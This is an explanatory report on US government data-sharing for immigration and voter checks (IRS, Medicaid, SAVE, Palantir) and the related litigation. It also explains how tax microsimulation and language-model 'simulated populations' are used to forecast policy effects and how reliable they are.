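Courts have disagreed about the IRS's agreement to share addresses with ICE. In May 2025, before the IRS had shared any addresses, a federal judge in Washington declined to block the agreement. Another judge there, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted further sharing in November. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts barred immigration officers from using the addresses they already had. Later that month an appeals court upheld the May decision, finding that the statute probably allows the IRS to share addresses. Two days later Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had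 broken the law about 42,695 times, because ICE had not supplied the valid address that the statute requires. The last two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the appeals court considered the agreement's terms and Kollar-Kotelly considered how officials had carried it out.

In June 2025, federal officials also gave immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income people. In August a judge in California blocked use of the data from 20 states that had sued. At the end of the year he allowed the government to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information. People who had applied for health cover could therefore be found through their applications.

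### Palantir's role

Palantir is the contractor critics name most often. Its Foundry software lets staff search several databases on one screen. ICE has used Palantir's case-management software since 2014, under presidents of both parties. In April 2025 the agency awarded the company about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, to help choose people for arrest and track departures. The New York Times reported the following month that at least four federal agencies were using Foundry, and that the government had spent more than $113 million with Palantir since Trump took office.

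The newspaper suggested that Foundry's spread could let the administration merge information from different agencies into detailed profiles of Americans, and ten Democratic members of Congress accused Palantir of helping to build a searchable "mega-database" of tax and other records. No public document has established that a single database of this kind exists.

Palantir denied that it was building a single database. It said it supplies software and does not own, collect or sell the data, that each agency decides what to load and who may see it, and that its products record what users do. This fairly answers the charge that the company itself is compiling files on Americans, but it does less to address the worry about government. By Palantir's own account, its customers set the permissions, and officials with broad permissions have little need for a single database.

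### SAVE and the voter rolls

The largest programme by number of people affected, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), started small. It grew out of a 1986 law and told agencies whether an immigrant was eligible for a benefit. States began using it to check voters in 2005, with little success. Users could check only one person at a time and had to supply an immigration number, which states often lacked and people born in the country do not have.

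In March 2025 an executive order on elections directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give states a free way to check voters' citizenship. The department overhauled SAVE with DOGE's help, and by May users could search by Social Security number and submit many names at once. In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2026), who represents the government before the Supreme Court, says a state official starts a search by uploading a spreadsheet with each person's name, date of birth, full or partial identity number and the reason for the check. SAVE compares these details with Social Security records to see whether they match and whether the person is a living citizen. If the details match but the records do not confirm a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, the software checks 16 more federal systems.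 An analyst reviews any case that remains open. If the analyst cannot confirm citizenship, SAVE tells the state to ask the person for proof.

The new version of SAVE could process more than a million verification requests a day, for benefits as well as voting. States had wanted this change, and five had sued the federal government because the old version could not resolve most of their queries.

By April 2026, states had run more than 60 million voter records through the system, which flagged about 21,000 people as potential non-citizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, NPR). Even if every flag were correct, only about one in 2,900 of the voters checked would be a non-citizen. Because non-citizens are so rare among these voters, a small error rate is enough to make many of the flags wrong.

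#### What happened in Texas

Texas offers the best evidence on how many voters SAVE wrongly flagged. The state compared its list of more than 18 million voters with SAVE and found 2,724 potential non-citizens, whose names it sent to county officials in October 2025 (Marfa Public Radio, 2025). County investigations have since confirmed that at least 578 of them are citizens. Knutson (2026) calls this an error rate of at least 21% in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*. Knutson writes for Democracy Docket, a site founded by a lawyer for the Democratic Party, but the count comes from the Texas Secretary of State. The rate is a minimum because nobody has established the status of some of the remaining 2,146 people. Some of them may be non-citizens. The same office had already used SAVE to identify 33 potential non-citizens who voted in November 2024,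 and had referred them for investigation, according to its release *Secretary Nelson Refers Potential Noncitizen Voting Cases for Investigation* (2025).

One of the citizens was Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became American as a teenager when his parents naturalised. Texas removed him from the roll after he missed the deadline to answer a letter asking for proof of citizenship. He renewed his passport, showed it to county officials and voted in the spring of 2026. SAVE had identified him correctly but lacked information about his citizenship, unlike Telangana's software, which confused Bismillah Bee's husband with a car owner. Immigration officials acknowledge that SAVE cannot verify some groups of foreign-born citizens.

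Texas may well have already had proof of citizenship for some of the others. Votebeat (2026) reported that the state was checking only in May 2026 whether any of the 2,724 had already shown such proof to the department that issues driving licences. Officials could have checked before any county wrote to a voter, which would have required one more search. By checking afterwards, they left the people flagged to prove their citizenship themselves.

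Each level of government could say that the other was responsible. Sauer argued that SAVE disqualifies nobody, because it never declares that a person is not a citizen and the states decide whom to remove. The states were acting on a federal result. Sauer's description is accurate, but for a voter who misses the letter, "not confirmed" has the same effect as "not a citizen". The arrangement was also not always as voluntary as it looked. According to Knutson, DHS leaders had tried to make some disaster and anti-terrorism funding depend on the use of SAVE.

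#### The litigation

The civic group League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued on 30 September 2025. DHS and the Social Security Administration published their Privacy Act notices only after the lawsuit, about five months after the new searches began. The public sent tens of thousands of negative comments, and the agencies changed nothing. Notice under the Act is meant to let people comment before a system starts, but this one was already in use.

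In November Judge Sparkle Sooknanan said she was "troubled" by the programme and doubted that it was lawful, The Washington Times (2025) reported. But she refused to halt it, because the plaintiffs had not yet shown harm that a later judgment could not repair. On 22 June 2026 she ruled for them, holding that the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul and had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. She wrote that they had "haphazardly combined and repurposed" the information of millions of Americans, including citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. Her order set aside both notices and the modified system.

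The government's main defence relies on Section 1373, a 1996 statute that requires immigration authorities to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship and bars other laws from restricting the exchange of such information. Sauer argued that Congress thereby authorised DHS to consult whatever records it needs, and overrode the privacy statutes in advance. He also argued that the disputed clause of the Social Security Act covers only records collected under laws passed since October 1990, and that Social Security numbers are older than that. Sooknanan thought Section 1373 was too narrow to support the government's reading. The central legal issue is whether the duty to answer states' questions also allows DHS to build a new system for finding the answers, and no higher court has issued a final ruling on it.

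DHS switched the modified system off at once. On 7 July 2026, over the government's objection, a federal judge in Florida ordered it to restore bulk searches and searches by Social Security number for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio. DHS had promised to keep both features when it settled the four states' own lawsuit in November 2025. For the rest of the summer, only those states had them.

On 4 September the federal appeals court in Washington refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. Martinez (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS’s Overhauled Voter Database*, reported the majority's view that the department's lawyers had not raised their points about the Social Security Act in time, and that those points would have failed anyway. The court also expedited the full appeal, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects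 bid*.

Three weeks later, on 25 September, the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order until the appeal, and any further appeal to the justices, is over, according to the docket of *Department of Homeland Security, et al., Applicants v. League of Women Voters* (2026). SAVE may therefore operate in its modified form while the courts decide whether that form is legal. In an unsigned opinion quoted in Stella's *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*, the majority said that her ruling would hinder federal efforts to help states run the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, objected that the majority had weighed the harm to the government and ignored the harm to lawful voters.

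An older law limited the immediate effect by barring states from systematically purging their voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. Jackson therefore expected states to make at most individual checks before November, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System*. That restriction ended with the election.

#### From checking lists to making them

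States use SAVE to check lists they have compiled. In March 2026 Trump ordered DHS to use SAVE and other federal data to create its own list of eligible citizens in each state. In August the Supreme Court let the government proceed while it appealed against a ruling that had blocked parts of the order. The Court's opinion in *Trump v. California* described the order as an internal directive that "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch". In September, however, the Court blocked the plan to use such lists to decide who could receive a postal ballot, Talking Points Memo reported. Under this approach, the executive has considerable freedom to compile data about people but less freedom to use the data against them.

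The administration also needed records from the states, which run elections and keep the voter rolls, so it could not get the rolls by ordering a federal department to supply them. Many states were slow to hand over their records. By mid-October a federal judge had declared the administration's project to send information on millions of voters to DHS unlawful, and the effort had mostly failed, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

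### How much of this was AI

Very little of this data consolidation has required AI. The order on information silos does not mention AI, and the DOGE cases concerned logins and permissions. The IRS answered ICE's request by comparing one list of names and addresses with another. As the government describes it, SAVE looks people up in a fixed sequence of databases and passes doubtful cases to a human analyst. No step in that description requires a machine-learning model, and an engineer could have built most of the system twenty years ago.

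Officials use machine learning at a later stage, when they act on the joined records. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a Palantir tool called ELITE, which shows ICE officers a map of people they might deport and scores how likely each address is to be current. Its sources include addresses from the federal health department. DHS's published list of its AI uses also includes a Palantir product that summarises and translates tips from the public. Scores and summaries save officers time, but someone must first obtain the addresses, and the lawsuits have been about that step.

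AI could weaken the Privacy Act of 1974 without any change to the law. The Act's main protections cover systems from which officials retrieve records by name, number or another personal identifier. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office warned that searches for patterns can fall outside this definition. Language models make such searches far easier because they can read millions of files and return everyone who fits a description.

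### How quickly the courts acted

| Records | In use from | First order restricting use | Interval | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | Late January 2025 | 8 February 2025 | About two weeks | Judges later readmitted trained staff |
| Social Security (DOGE) | February 2025 | 20 March 2025 | About five weeks | Supreme Court restored access in June 2025 |
| Taxpayers' addresses | August 2025 | 21 November 2025 | Three and a half months | Conflicting rulings by February 2026 |
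| Federal personnel files | By February 2025 | June 2025 | About four months | Access withdrawn; ruled unlawful in October 2026, remedy undecided |
| SAVE | May 2025 | 22 June 2026 | 13 months | Off in most states for three months, then restored |

The longest delay was in the programme that affected the most people. One reason is that plaintiffs seeking an urgent order must show that they are about to suffer serious harm, but people cannot tell when a database is being searched for their records. Nel learned from a letter that Texas doubted his citizenship. By the time enough people have received such letters to prove the harm, the search is over.

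The government disabled SAVE because of one district judge's ruling, four months before a national election that the president had said was at risk from non-citizen voters. That is considerable evidence that courts can still stop a data programme. Compliance was less complete at the Social Security Administration, where DOGE staff still had access to personal records after Judge Hollander barred it. In both cases, the Supreme Court restored access before the appeals were finished. An interim order like this can decide the outcome in practice, because if a state checks its whole voter roll while the stay lasts, a later ruling that the search was illegal will not undo the check.

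Withdrawing access also does not reveal what happened to the data while DOGE had it. The federal workers have asked Judge Cote to order the deletion of anything that DOGE extracted from their files. To comply, the government would have to know what its staff copied and where they put it. In the Social Security Administration's case, the government did not tell a court until January 2026 that records had passed through an unapproved server the previous year.

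## How policy simulation works and how far its forecasts can be trusted

Policy simulation uses a model to estimate a policy's effects before a government adopts it. A minister choosing between two tax rates, for example, needs to know what each would do next year, while joined records can show only what people earn, own and claim now. Established models calculate effects from household survey data, while newer ones prompt language models to answer or act as members of the public. All of these models depend on assumptions, so whoever chooses the assumptions can change the forecast.

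### Adding up households

The microsimulation behind Britain's forecast for ending the two-child limit compared a sample of households under the old and new rules. To scale such a sample up to the whole country, analysts give each household a weight, which is the number of real households it represents. The effect on the government's revenue is then:

Revenue change = sum over households of weight × [(tax − benefits) under new rules − (tax − benefits) under old rules]

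Analysts can sort the same results by income, region or family type to see who gains and who loses.

Suppose a country has one million households earning £10,000 a year, two million earning £30,000 and one million earning £100,000. The government raises the tax on income above £12,000 from 20% to 25% and leaves benefits unchanged. If nobody changes their behaviour, a household on £30,000 pays an extra 5% of £18,000, or £900. A household on £100,000 pays an extra £4,400, and the government raises an extra £6.2 billion in total.

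But people do respond to taxes, for example by working fewer hours, paying more into a pension or hiding some of their income. Economists summarise these responses with an elasticity. Here, an elasticity of 0.4 means that taxable income (measured before the £12,000 allowance) falls by 0.4% for every 1% fall in the share of an extra pound that a household keeps. The tax rise cuts that share from 80p to 75p, a fall of 6.25%, so households above the threshold report 2.5% less income. The £30,000 household now reports £29,250 and pays £4,312.50, which is £712.50 more than before the tax rise.

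| Income before the change | Households | Extra tax each, no response | Total | Extra tax each, elasticity 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 million | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £30,000 | 2 million | £900 | £1.8bn | £712.50 | £1.425bn |
| £100,000 | 1 million | £4,400 | £4.4bn | £3,775 | £3.775bn |
| **All** | 4 million | | **£6.2bn** | | **£5.2bn** |

The £1 billion gap comes entirely from the assumed elasticity, which is not in the survey. Each additional 0.1 on the elasticity lowers the forecast revenue by another £250 million. A finance minister who wants the tax rise can assume no response and announce £6.2 billion, while one who opposes it can assume an elasticity of 0.8 and announce only £4.2 billion. Both can do this without altering a household's record or making an arithmetic mistake. If the ministry publishes only the total, legislators cannot tell how much of it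 depends on the assumption, which is one reason some of them fund independent budget offices as rival forecasters.

The model's estimates of who pays are more dependable. Households on £100,000 contribute 71% of the extra revenue if nobody responds and 73% with an elasticity of 0.4. The shares are this stable because the example gives every household the same elasticity. If rich households respond more strongly than others, as they may if they have better accountants, the shares would change too.

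### PolicyEngine and the repair of survey data

A microsimulation also inherits the errors in its survey. High earners are hard to survey, and people often under-report benefits and some kinds of income. If the survey in the example had missed some of the richest households, and there were really 1.1 million of them, the tax rise would bring in £440 million more than the model estimated, before any change in behaviour.

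PolicyEngine, a free and open-source microsimulation, uses machine learning to correct these errors. HM Treasury's *Policy Engine UK*, a transparency record from December 2024, says the British finance ministry was exploring PolicyEngine as a supplement to its own model for advising on how tax and welfare changes affect households, but was not using it at the time.

The program first combines several years of the Family Resources Survey, which the Department for Work and Pensions also used, and copies every row. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then fills in new incomes for the copies. It learns from tax records how income varies with characteristics that the survey also records. The copies start with a weight of zero. The program then adjusts the weights in many small steps, a method called gradient descent, to bring the survey's totals closer to official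 figures for population, income, taxes and benefits. A copied household with a very high income gains weight only if this brings the totals closer. Further random forests add wealth and spending from other surveys. Finally, the program projects the data to the year of the policy.

This corrects the totals, but a household assembled from several sources could still combine an income, rent and savings that no real family has. The Treasury had not directly evaluated the random forest's predictions, but it had compared PolicyEngine's results with those of its existing model. For National Insurance, a payroll tax, almost 60% of the two models' calculations were within 0.5% of each other. The Treasury called this very accurate, though about two in five differed by more. The income tax results were "less promising". The Treasury thought this was probably because it had struggled to find comparable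 variables, and it planned more tests.

PolicyEngine's openness may matter as much as its accuracy. *Enhancing, localising and democratising tax-benefit policy analysis*, which describes a project the Nuffield Foundation is funding to improve PolicyEngine, says most microsimulation models are proprietary or expensive. Think tanks, academics and parliamentarians already use PolicyEngine, so an MP who doubts a minister's figure can run the policy through a model the minister does not control. The two results will not match exactly, because some of the data the Treasury used is available only to approved organisations.

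### When simulated people affect one another

Households in a basic microsimulation don't affect one another. If a benefit rise lets thousands of families bid for the same few flats, rents may go up, but the model will hold them constant. Agent-based models can include such effects because they simulate many individuals, each following rules and reacting to the others. In a model of a crowd leaving a stadium, each person might walk towards the nearest exit and slow down when the space ahead is full. A jam forms where two streams of people meet, even though nobody programmed it.

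Someone has to write all of those rules. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026), a paper by staff of the consultancy PwC, describes this as a bottleneck that limits agent-based models to behaviour experts already understand well. Fixed rules are also bad at representing how people respond to ambiguous instructions, or a parent who walks against the crowd to find a child. Researchers have therefore begun to replace the rules with language models, which have learned patterns of human behaviour from text.

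### How researchers build a simulated population

A simulated population is a set of language-model agents prompted to answer or act as members of the public. The cheapest way to build one is from census tables. A program draws ages, regions, incomes and occupations in roughly the same proportions as the real population and turns each combination into a short description of a person. The language model then answers as that person, for example a 45-year-old nurse who rents a flat in Leeds.

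A more expensive method simulates real individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a person, the researchers put the transcript, the survey answers or both into the prompt, leaving out the answers they wanted to predict.

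Researchers can then ask the agents almost anything they might ask people. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), agents based on an international survey of adult skills evaluated Canada's national AI strategy. The paper also cites earlier work that tested a universal basic income on more than 10,000 agents. To estimate a policy's effect, researchers ask agents the same question with and without the policy and take the difference between the answers.

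Researchers can score the answers by checking whether each agent agrees with the person it copies, or whether the whole set of answers has the same average and spread as a real survey. They can also compare the estimated effect of a message or policy with its effect in an experiment on people. A simulation can score well on one measure and badly on another, and policymakers usually care most about the estimated effect.

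### How closely the agents resemble people

The idea became popular in 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 demographic backstories and reproduced the spread of opinion in a US national election survey. They called the technique silicon sampling, as *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) recounts. The first version of the interview study, from 2024, reported that agents matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

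That ratio sounds better than it is, because many survey questions have a popular answer that is easy to guess. Park and colleagues have since updated their study with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, and added simpler comparisons:

| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent given demographics only | 60.4% |
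| Agent given the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent given interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Agents built from demographics, the kind a government could produce from a census, were barely more accurate than predicting the same answer for everyone. Interviews and surveys closed much of the remaining gap. But decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6% once trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, so the language model's main advantage is that it needs no such training. Extra information about people did not improve predictions of their choices in the money games, where none of the prompted agents did better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

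Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then put both the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, measured by how close they came to the person's answer on the response scale. Agents given only demographic information scored 74.6%, a statistical tie. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins perfectly tracked which people gave higher or lower answers. The twins also estimated averages poorly. The researchers calculate that using twins to estimate the average answer was about as accurate as asking ten real people.

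The two studies used different models and measures, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Park's agents did best on long-standing attitudes to subjects such as religion and politics, which interviews and surveys often reveal indirectly. Peng's study tested its twins on unfamiliar material, which is closer to a government's situation when it proposes something new.

#### Too little disagreement

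Simulated people also tend to agree with one another too much. Suppose 60% of retired homeowners support a new property tax. If a language model answers for each of them in turn and always gives the most likely reply, the simulation will show 100% support. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that questioning the model one persona at a time often produced little or no variation for this reason. Asking the model to estimate the whole group's split avoids this problem but can make some groups look more divided than they are.

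*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) measured this shortfall in variation among company finance chiefs over 93 quarters. The average standard deviation of optimism scores was 16.5 for real executives and 12.3 for the simulated panel, or about 25% lower. The simulated panel had 90% of the real variation when the executives had answered earlier surveys, but only 26% when they were answering for the first time. Park's interviews and surveys also raised the variation in simulated survey answers, from 70% of the real level to 87%.

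This error matters to a government because the people it most needs to hear from may be a minority within their group. A benefit change that suits most disabled claimants but ruins a few could look harmless in a simulation where all disabled claimants give the same answer. Someone who reads only the simulation will also underestimate how much opposition to expect.

### Predicting what a policy will do

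The largest test of predicted effects is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and had GPT-4, now an old model, predict how different messages would change people's answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation held for experiments unpublished when the model's training ended, so it did not come simply from results in the training data. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of expert forecasts.

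But a forecast can correlate perfectly with reality and still get the size of every effect wrong. If three policies change support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, it ranks them correctly but doubles every effect. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were also around twice the real ones.

Halving the predictions would be a sensible correction, and a similar one does help. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the same archive and rescaled GPT-4's predictions for each study by a factor learned from the other studies. GPT-4's squared error was only 10% lower than the error from always predicting no effect before rescaling, and 66% lower afterwards.

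The right correction varies. Park's team ran five experiments on people and on Claude Opus 5.5 agents, and the median agent effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic prompts and 4.9 times too large with interviews and surveys. In one experiment, the message had no detectable effect on people, but demographic agents showed a clear increase and survey-based agents a clear decrease. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two climate experiments and found no sign of exaggeration. On one measure, beliefs about what others think, the model's answers moved by only 0.065 standard deviations, while people's moved by 0.351. These experiments are too few to establish whether the model, the prompt or the subject matter explains the difference. A ministry would need experiments on people, testing policies close to its own, to know whether to adjust a forecast up or down, and by how much.

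Shao and colleagues also show how easily a simulation can pass a validation test. They counted a prediction as correct if it was statistically equivalent to the human effect, within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons. A rule that always predicted no effect passed on 72, because many of the real effects were small. GPT-4 still showed predictive skill, since it passed on 16 comparisons where the "no effect" rule failed, and a simulation that ignored the messages would have passed on fewer than two of those by chance. But anyone selling a policy simulator could truthfully advertise the 58 matches without mentioning that predicting no effect produced 72.

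#### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

Governments usually simulate policies that nobody has tried, so they have no experiment to compare with the forecast. They are more likely to check whether the agents' ordinary answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that check works, using data on 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change.

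Three language models imitated individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to real responses. But their errors in estimating the effects of the 11 interventions were about twice as large (around 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4). Across countries, the realism of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects. When the researchers picked the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the errors in estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. For one model's estimates of action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

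Estimates of what people would do were the worst. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action. Among simulated ones it was 0.39, and with one prompt it was 0.75. The models apparently exaggerated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. That error would be serious for a government that wants to know whether people will insulate their homes, and not just whether they approve of insulation. The models tested were small and older, so current systems may do better. But even a larger model that gives realistic answers can misjudge a policy's effect, because the effect is the difference between the answers with and without the policy, and the two sets of answers can be wrong by different amounts.

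### Forecasting unfamiliar policies

A new policy often comes with arguments that people have not heard before. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes a government agency that gives 10,000 simulated citizens balanced arguments about a new tax and measures how their opinions shift. The paper tests whether language models can simulate this by comparing how personas change their minds with how people do in such deliberations. All five leading models failed, mostly on subjects connected with the persona's identity. A model may describe accurately what conservatives or trade unionists think but still be unable to predict what would change their minds.

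There is less evidence on actual behaviour. Koaik and colleagues simulated how residents of the United Arab Emirates moved around during the Covid-19 pandemic, using just ten personas. After calibrating the results on a year of phone-location data, they reported an average error 20.7% below that of a conventional statistical model across six kinds of place. However, the simulation was worse for three of them, namely grocery shops, public transport and homes. The conventional model did exceptionally badly on workplaces, and without them the simulation's average error would have been about 18% higher than the conventional model's.

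An AI simulation's forecast can depend heavily on its starting assumption. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) applied a model trained on published survey results from about 40 countries to a planned metro closure that would delay about 28,300 residents. Imam's company sells the platform based on the model. A standard travel elasticity suggested that 9.3% of those residents would change their behaviour. Given that figure as a starting point, the model forecast 11.8%. Without it, the forecast was 45% and barely varied with the length of the delay. A transport authority could therefore plan for about 3,300 people or for nearly 13,000, depending on the set-up. Unlike most sellers of forecasts, Imam has recorded the 11.8% forecast in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that others can check it after the closure.

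#### PolicyCast

Ministers also want to know whether a bill will pass and who will gain or lose from it. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyCast, a test built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. The models received information from before each decision and had to predict what came next.

The researchers scored each method on 99 bills whose outcomes were known, averaging the share of successful bills and the share of failed bills it predicted correctly. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress, where few such bills become law, scored 0.86. Adding a record of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89. A system of several agents scored 0.96, but its models were trained after most of the bills had been introduced, so their training data may have included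 some of the outcomes.

The same study tested whether agents playing companies, regulators and campaigners could forecast a policy's effects by talking to one another. A single prompt covering all the parties was better than separate agents at predicting who would benefit and who would be harmed. Letting the agents talk for twenty rounds did not consistently improve their forecasts. A small model trained on past cases did better than much larger models that relied on prompting.

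The agents' conversations were also misleading. When one agent proposed an action to another, the recipient adopted it 35.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% when there was no proposal. But simply listing the action as an option raised adoption to 40.5%, so the agents' arguments had apparently not persuaded them. In a simulation of American controls on semiconductor exports, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese parties. When the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. An official could therefore make a compromise look possible or hopeless by editing the instructions, and the transcript would still read like a plausible negotiation.

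### When people react to the policy or the forecast

All these methods face an objection that better data would not remove. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistical patterns may break down when a government tries to exploit them, because the patterns reflect what people expected under the old policy, and a new policy changes people's expectations and behaviour.

The elasticity of 0.4 in the tax example illustrates the Lucas critique. Economists might have measured it when taxes rose slightly and most people expected the rise to be temporary. If people believe the new rate is permanent, more of them may retire early, move abroad or set up a company to receive their income. The elasticity would then understate their response, even if it was accurate for the earlier rise.

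*LLM Economist* (2025) tries to address this by having language-model workers react afresh each time a simulated planner changes the tax rates. The workers also vote on who the planner should be, and the paper argues that this weakens Lucas's objection. Agents that reason about new rules have an advantage over a fixed elasticity. But they learned how people behave from text written under existing policies, and their failure to respond to new arguments as people do suggests that the problem remains.

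Economists can partly defend their forecasts when the policy change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the public may take a long time to notice a modest shift in policy, so old patterns of behaviour survive for a while. A forecast for a one-point rise in a familiar tax therefore deserves more trust than a forecast for replacing the tax system. This means that forecasts are least reliable for the most ambitious plans, which is where leaders need them most.

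People can also react to the forecast itself. If a government announces that its model predicts a petrol shortage, drivers will fill their tanks and may cause one. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, placed a language-model "mayor" in a simulated city of one million people. Every week the mayor received the latest case numbers, forecast the next week's and decided how far to restrict businesses. In one version, residents also became more careful as cases rose. Their caution multiplied transmission by 1/(1 + 0.0005 × *C*), where *C* is the previous day's reported cases, so 1,000 cases would cut transmission by a third even without restrictions.

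Under these conditions it is hard to judge a forecast afterwards. Suppose the mayor expects 2,000 cases a day without restrictions, closes the restaurants and sees only 500. The forecast may have been right and the closure effective, or residents may have stayed at home anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the restaurants had stayed open, so a leader can claim credit for preventing a disaster that was never coming. A system that tracks the effects of laws after they pass, such as the one announced in the United Arab Emirates, faces the same difficulty unless the government creates a comparison, such as by introducing a policy in some areas before others.

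Giving the simulated mayor a paragraph explaining how infections, public caution and restrictions affect one another cut the year's cases by about a third in the simpler version of the city. Averaging the decisions of ten mayors without that explanation raised cases by about a third. Agreement among several copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that a decision is sound.

### What the forecasts are good for

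Simulation has proved most useful where officials could check it against something they knew. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), Li, Das and Shirado spent 16 months with the emergency-preparedness team of an American university. They began by simulating 100 agents spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The officials did not trust the simulation, because much of the real discussion would happen in private channels and they could not check the results.

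The team next simulated evacuating the annual graduation ceremony, a stadium event that officials could watch. Early versions had obvious mistakes that proved useful. One official saw that the agents all walked at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities. When the researchers observed the 2025 ceremony, they realised that more than half of the attendees were relatives and friends, and that students looking for them caused the worst congestion. The final version had about 13,000 agents. A language model made their decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary rules governed how they moved.

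Officials judged that the simulation reproduced a normal departure from the ceremony well enough to try out emergencies. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit cut by 23% the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave, while moving the stewards made little difference. The university adopted new guidance for stewards and separate procedures for different emergencies, and began reviewing whether it could open the exit. The ceremony has not yet been evacuated in a real emergency, so nobody has tested whether the changes make people safer. But the officials knew what a normal ceremony looked like, had the authority to change the procedures and could see why the exit helped. Few of these conditions hold for long-term climate planning or simulated international crises.

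Ranking options is another reasonable use. A health ministry with 50 possible vaccination messages could simulate all of them and test the best five on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses this approach and warns that the simulated ranking will look more precise than it is, so messages that finish close together may be tied. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. In both cases, a wrong simulation wastes some time and money, but the test on people can catch the mistake before the policy reaches the public.

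Microsimulation deserves a larger role in policymaking. A legislature can use it to see who would pay under a proposed tax, and to estimate a range for the revenue if the ministry publishes results for several elasticities. It is much less reliable for large reforms that would change how people work or where they live.

The evidence does not support using simulated populations to set the size of a budget, predict how people will behave under an unfamiliar law, represent the views of minorities or replace a public consultation. Even a perfect simulation would lack real respondents, who can object to the question, organise against the proposal or take the government to court. Officials choose every question put to simulated citizens and can rerun the simulation in private until they get the answer they want.

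## AI in drafting rules and deciding cases

A forecast is usually one line in a minister's briefing. Officials have traditionally written the rest, including the summary of the evidence and the list of options. Language models can now do this work in minutes, whether for a minister choosing a policy or a caseworker deciding a claim. Governments generally promise that a person will still make the final decision, which is a stronger safeguard if that person can find out what the software left out.

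### From the full file to the signature

Suppose an education minister must decide whether to close some small rural schools. The ministry holds 4,000 relevant documents of about ten pages each, and an AI system summarizes them in a two-page briefing.

The system first retrieves material. In a common method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, that represent their meaning. It then compares the question *q* with each document *d*:

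similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the numbers in each list. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, one for money and one for road safety. The question "What would closing small schools save?" might be (0.9, 0.1), a budget report (0.8, 0.2) and a parent's letter about an icy mountain road (0.2, 0.9). The report scores 0.99 and the letter 0.32. If the system keeps the best 20 documents, it drops the letter along with 3,979 others. The minister sees none of them and has no way to know that a question about "effects" might have retrieved the letter.

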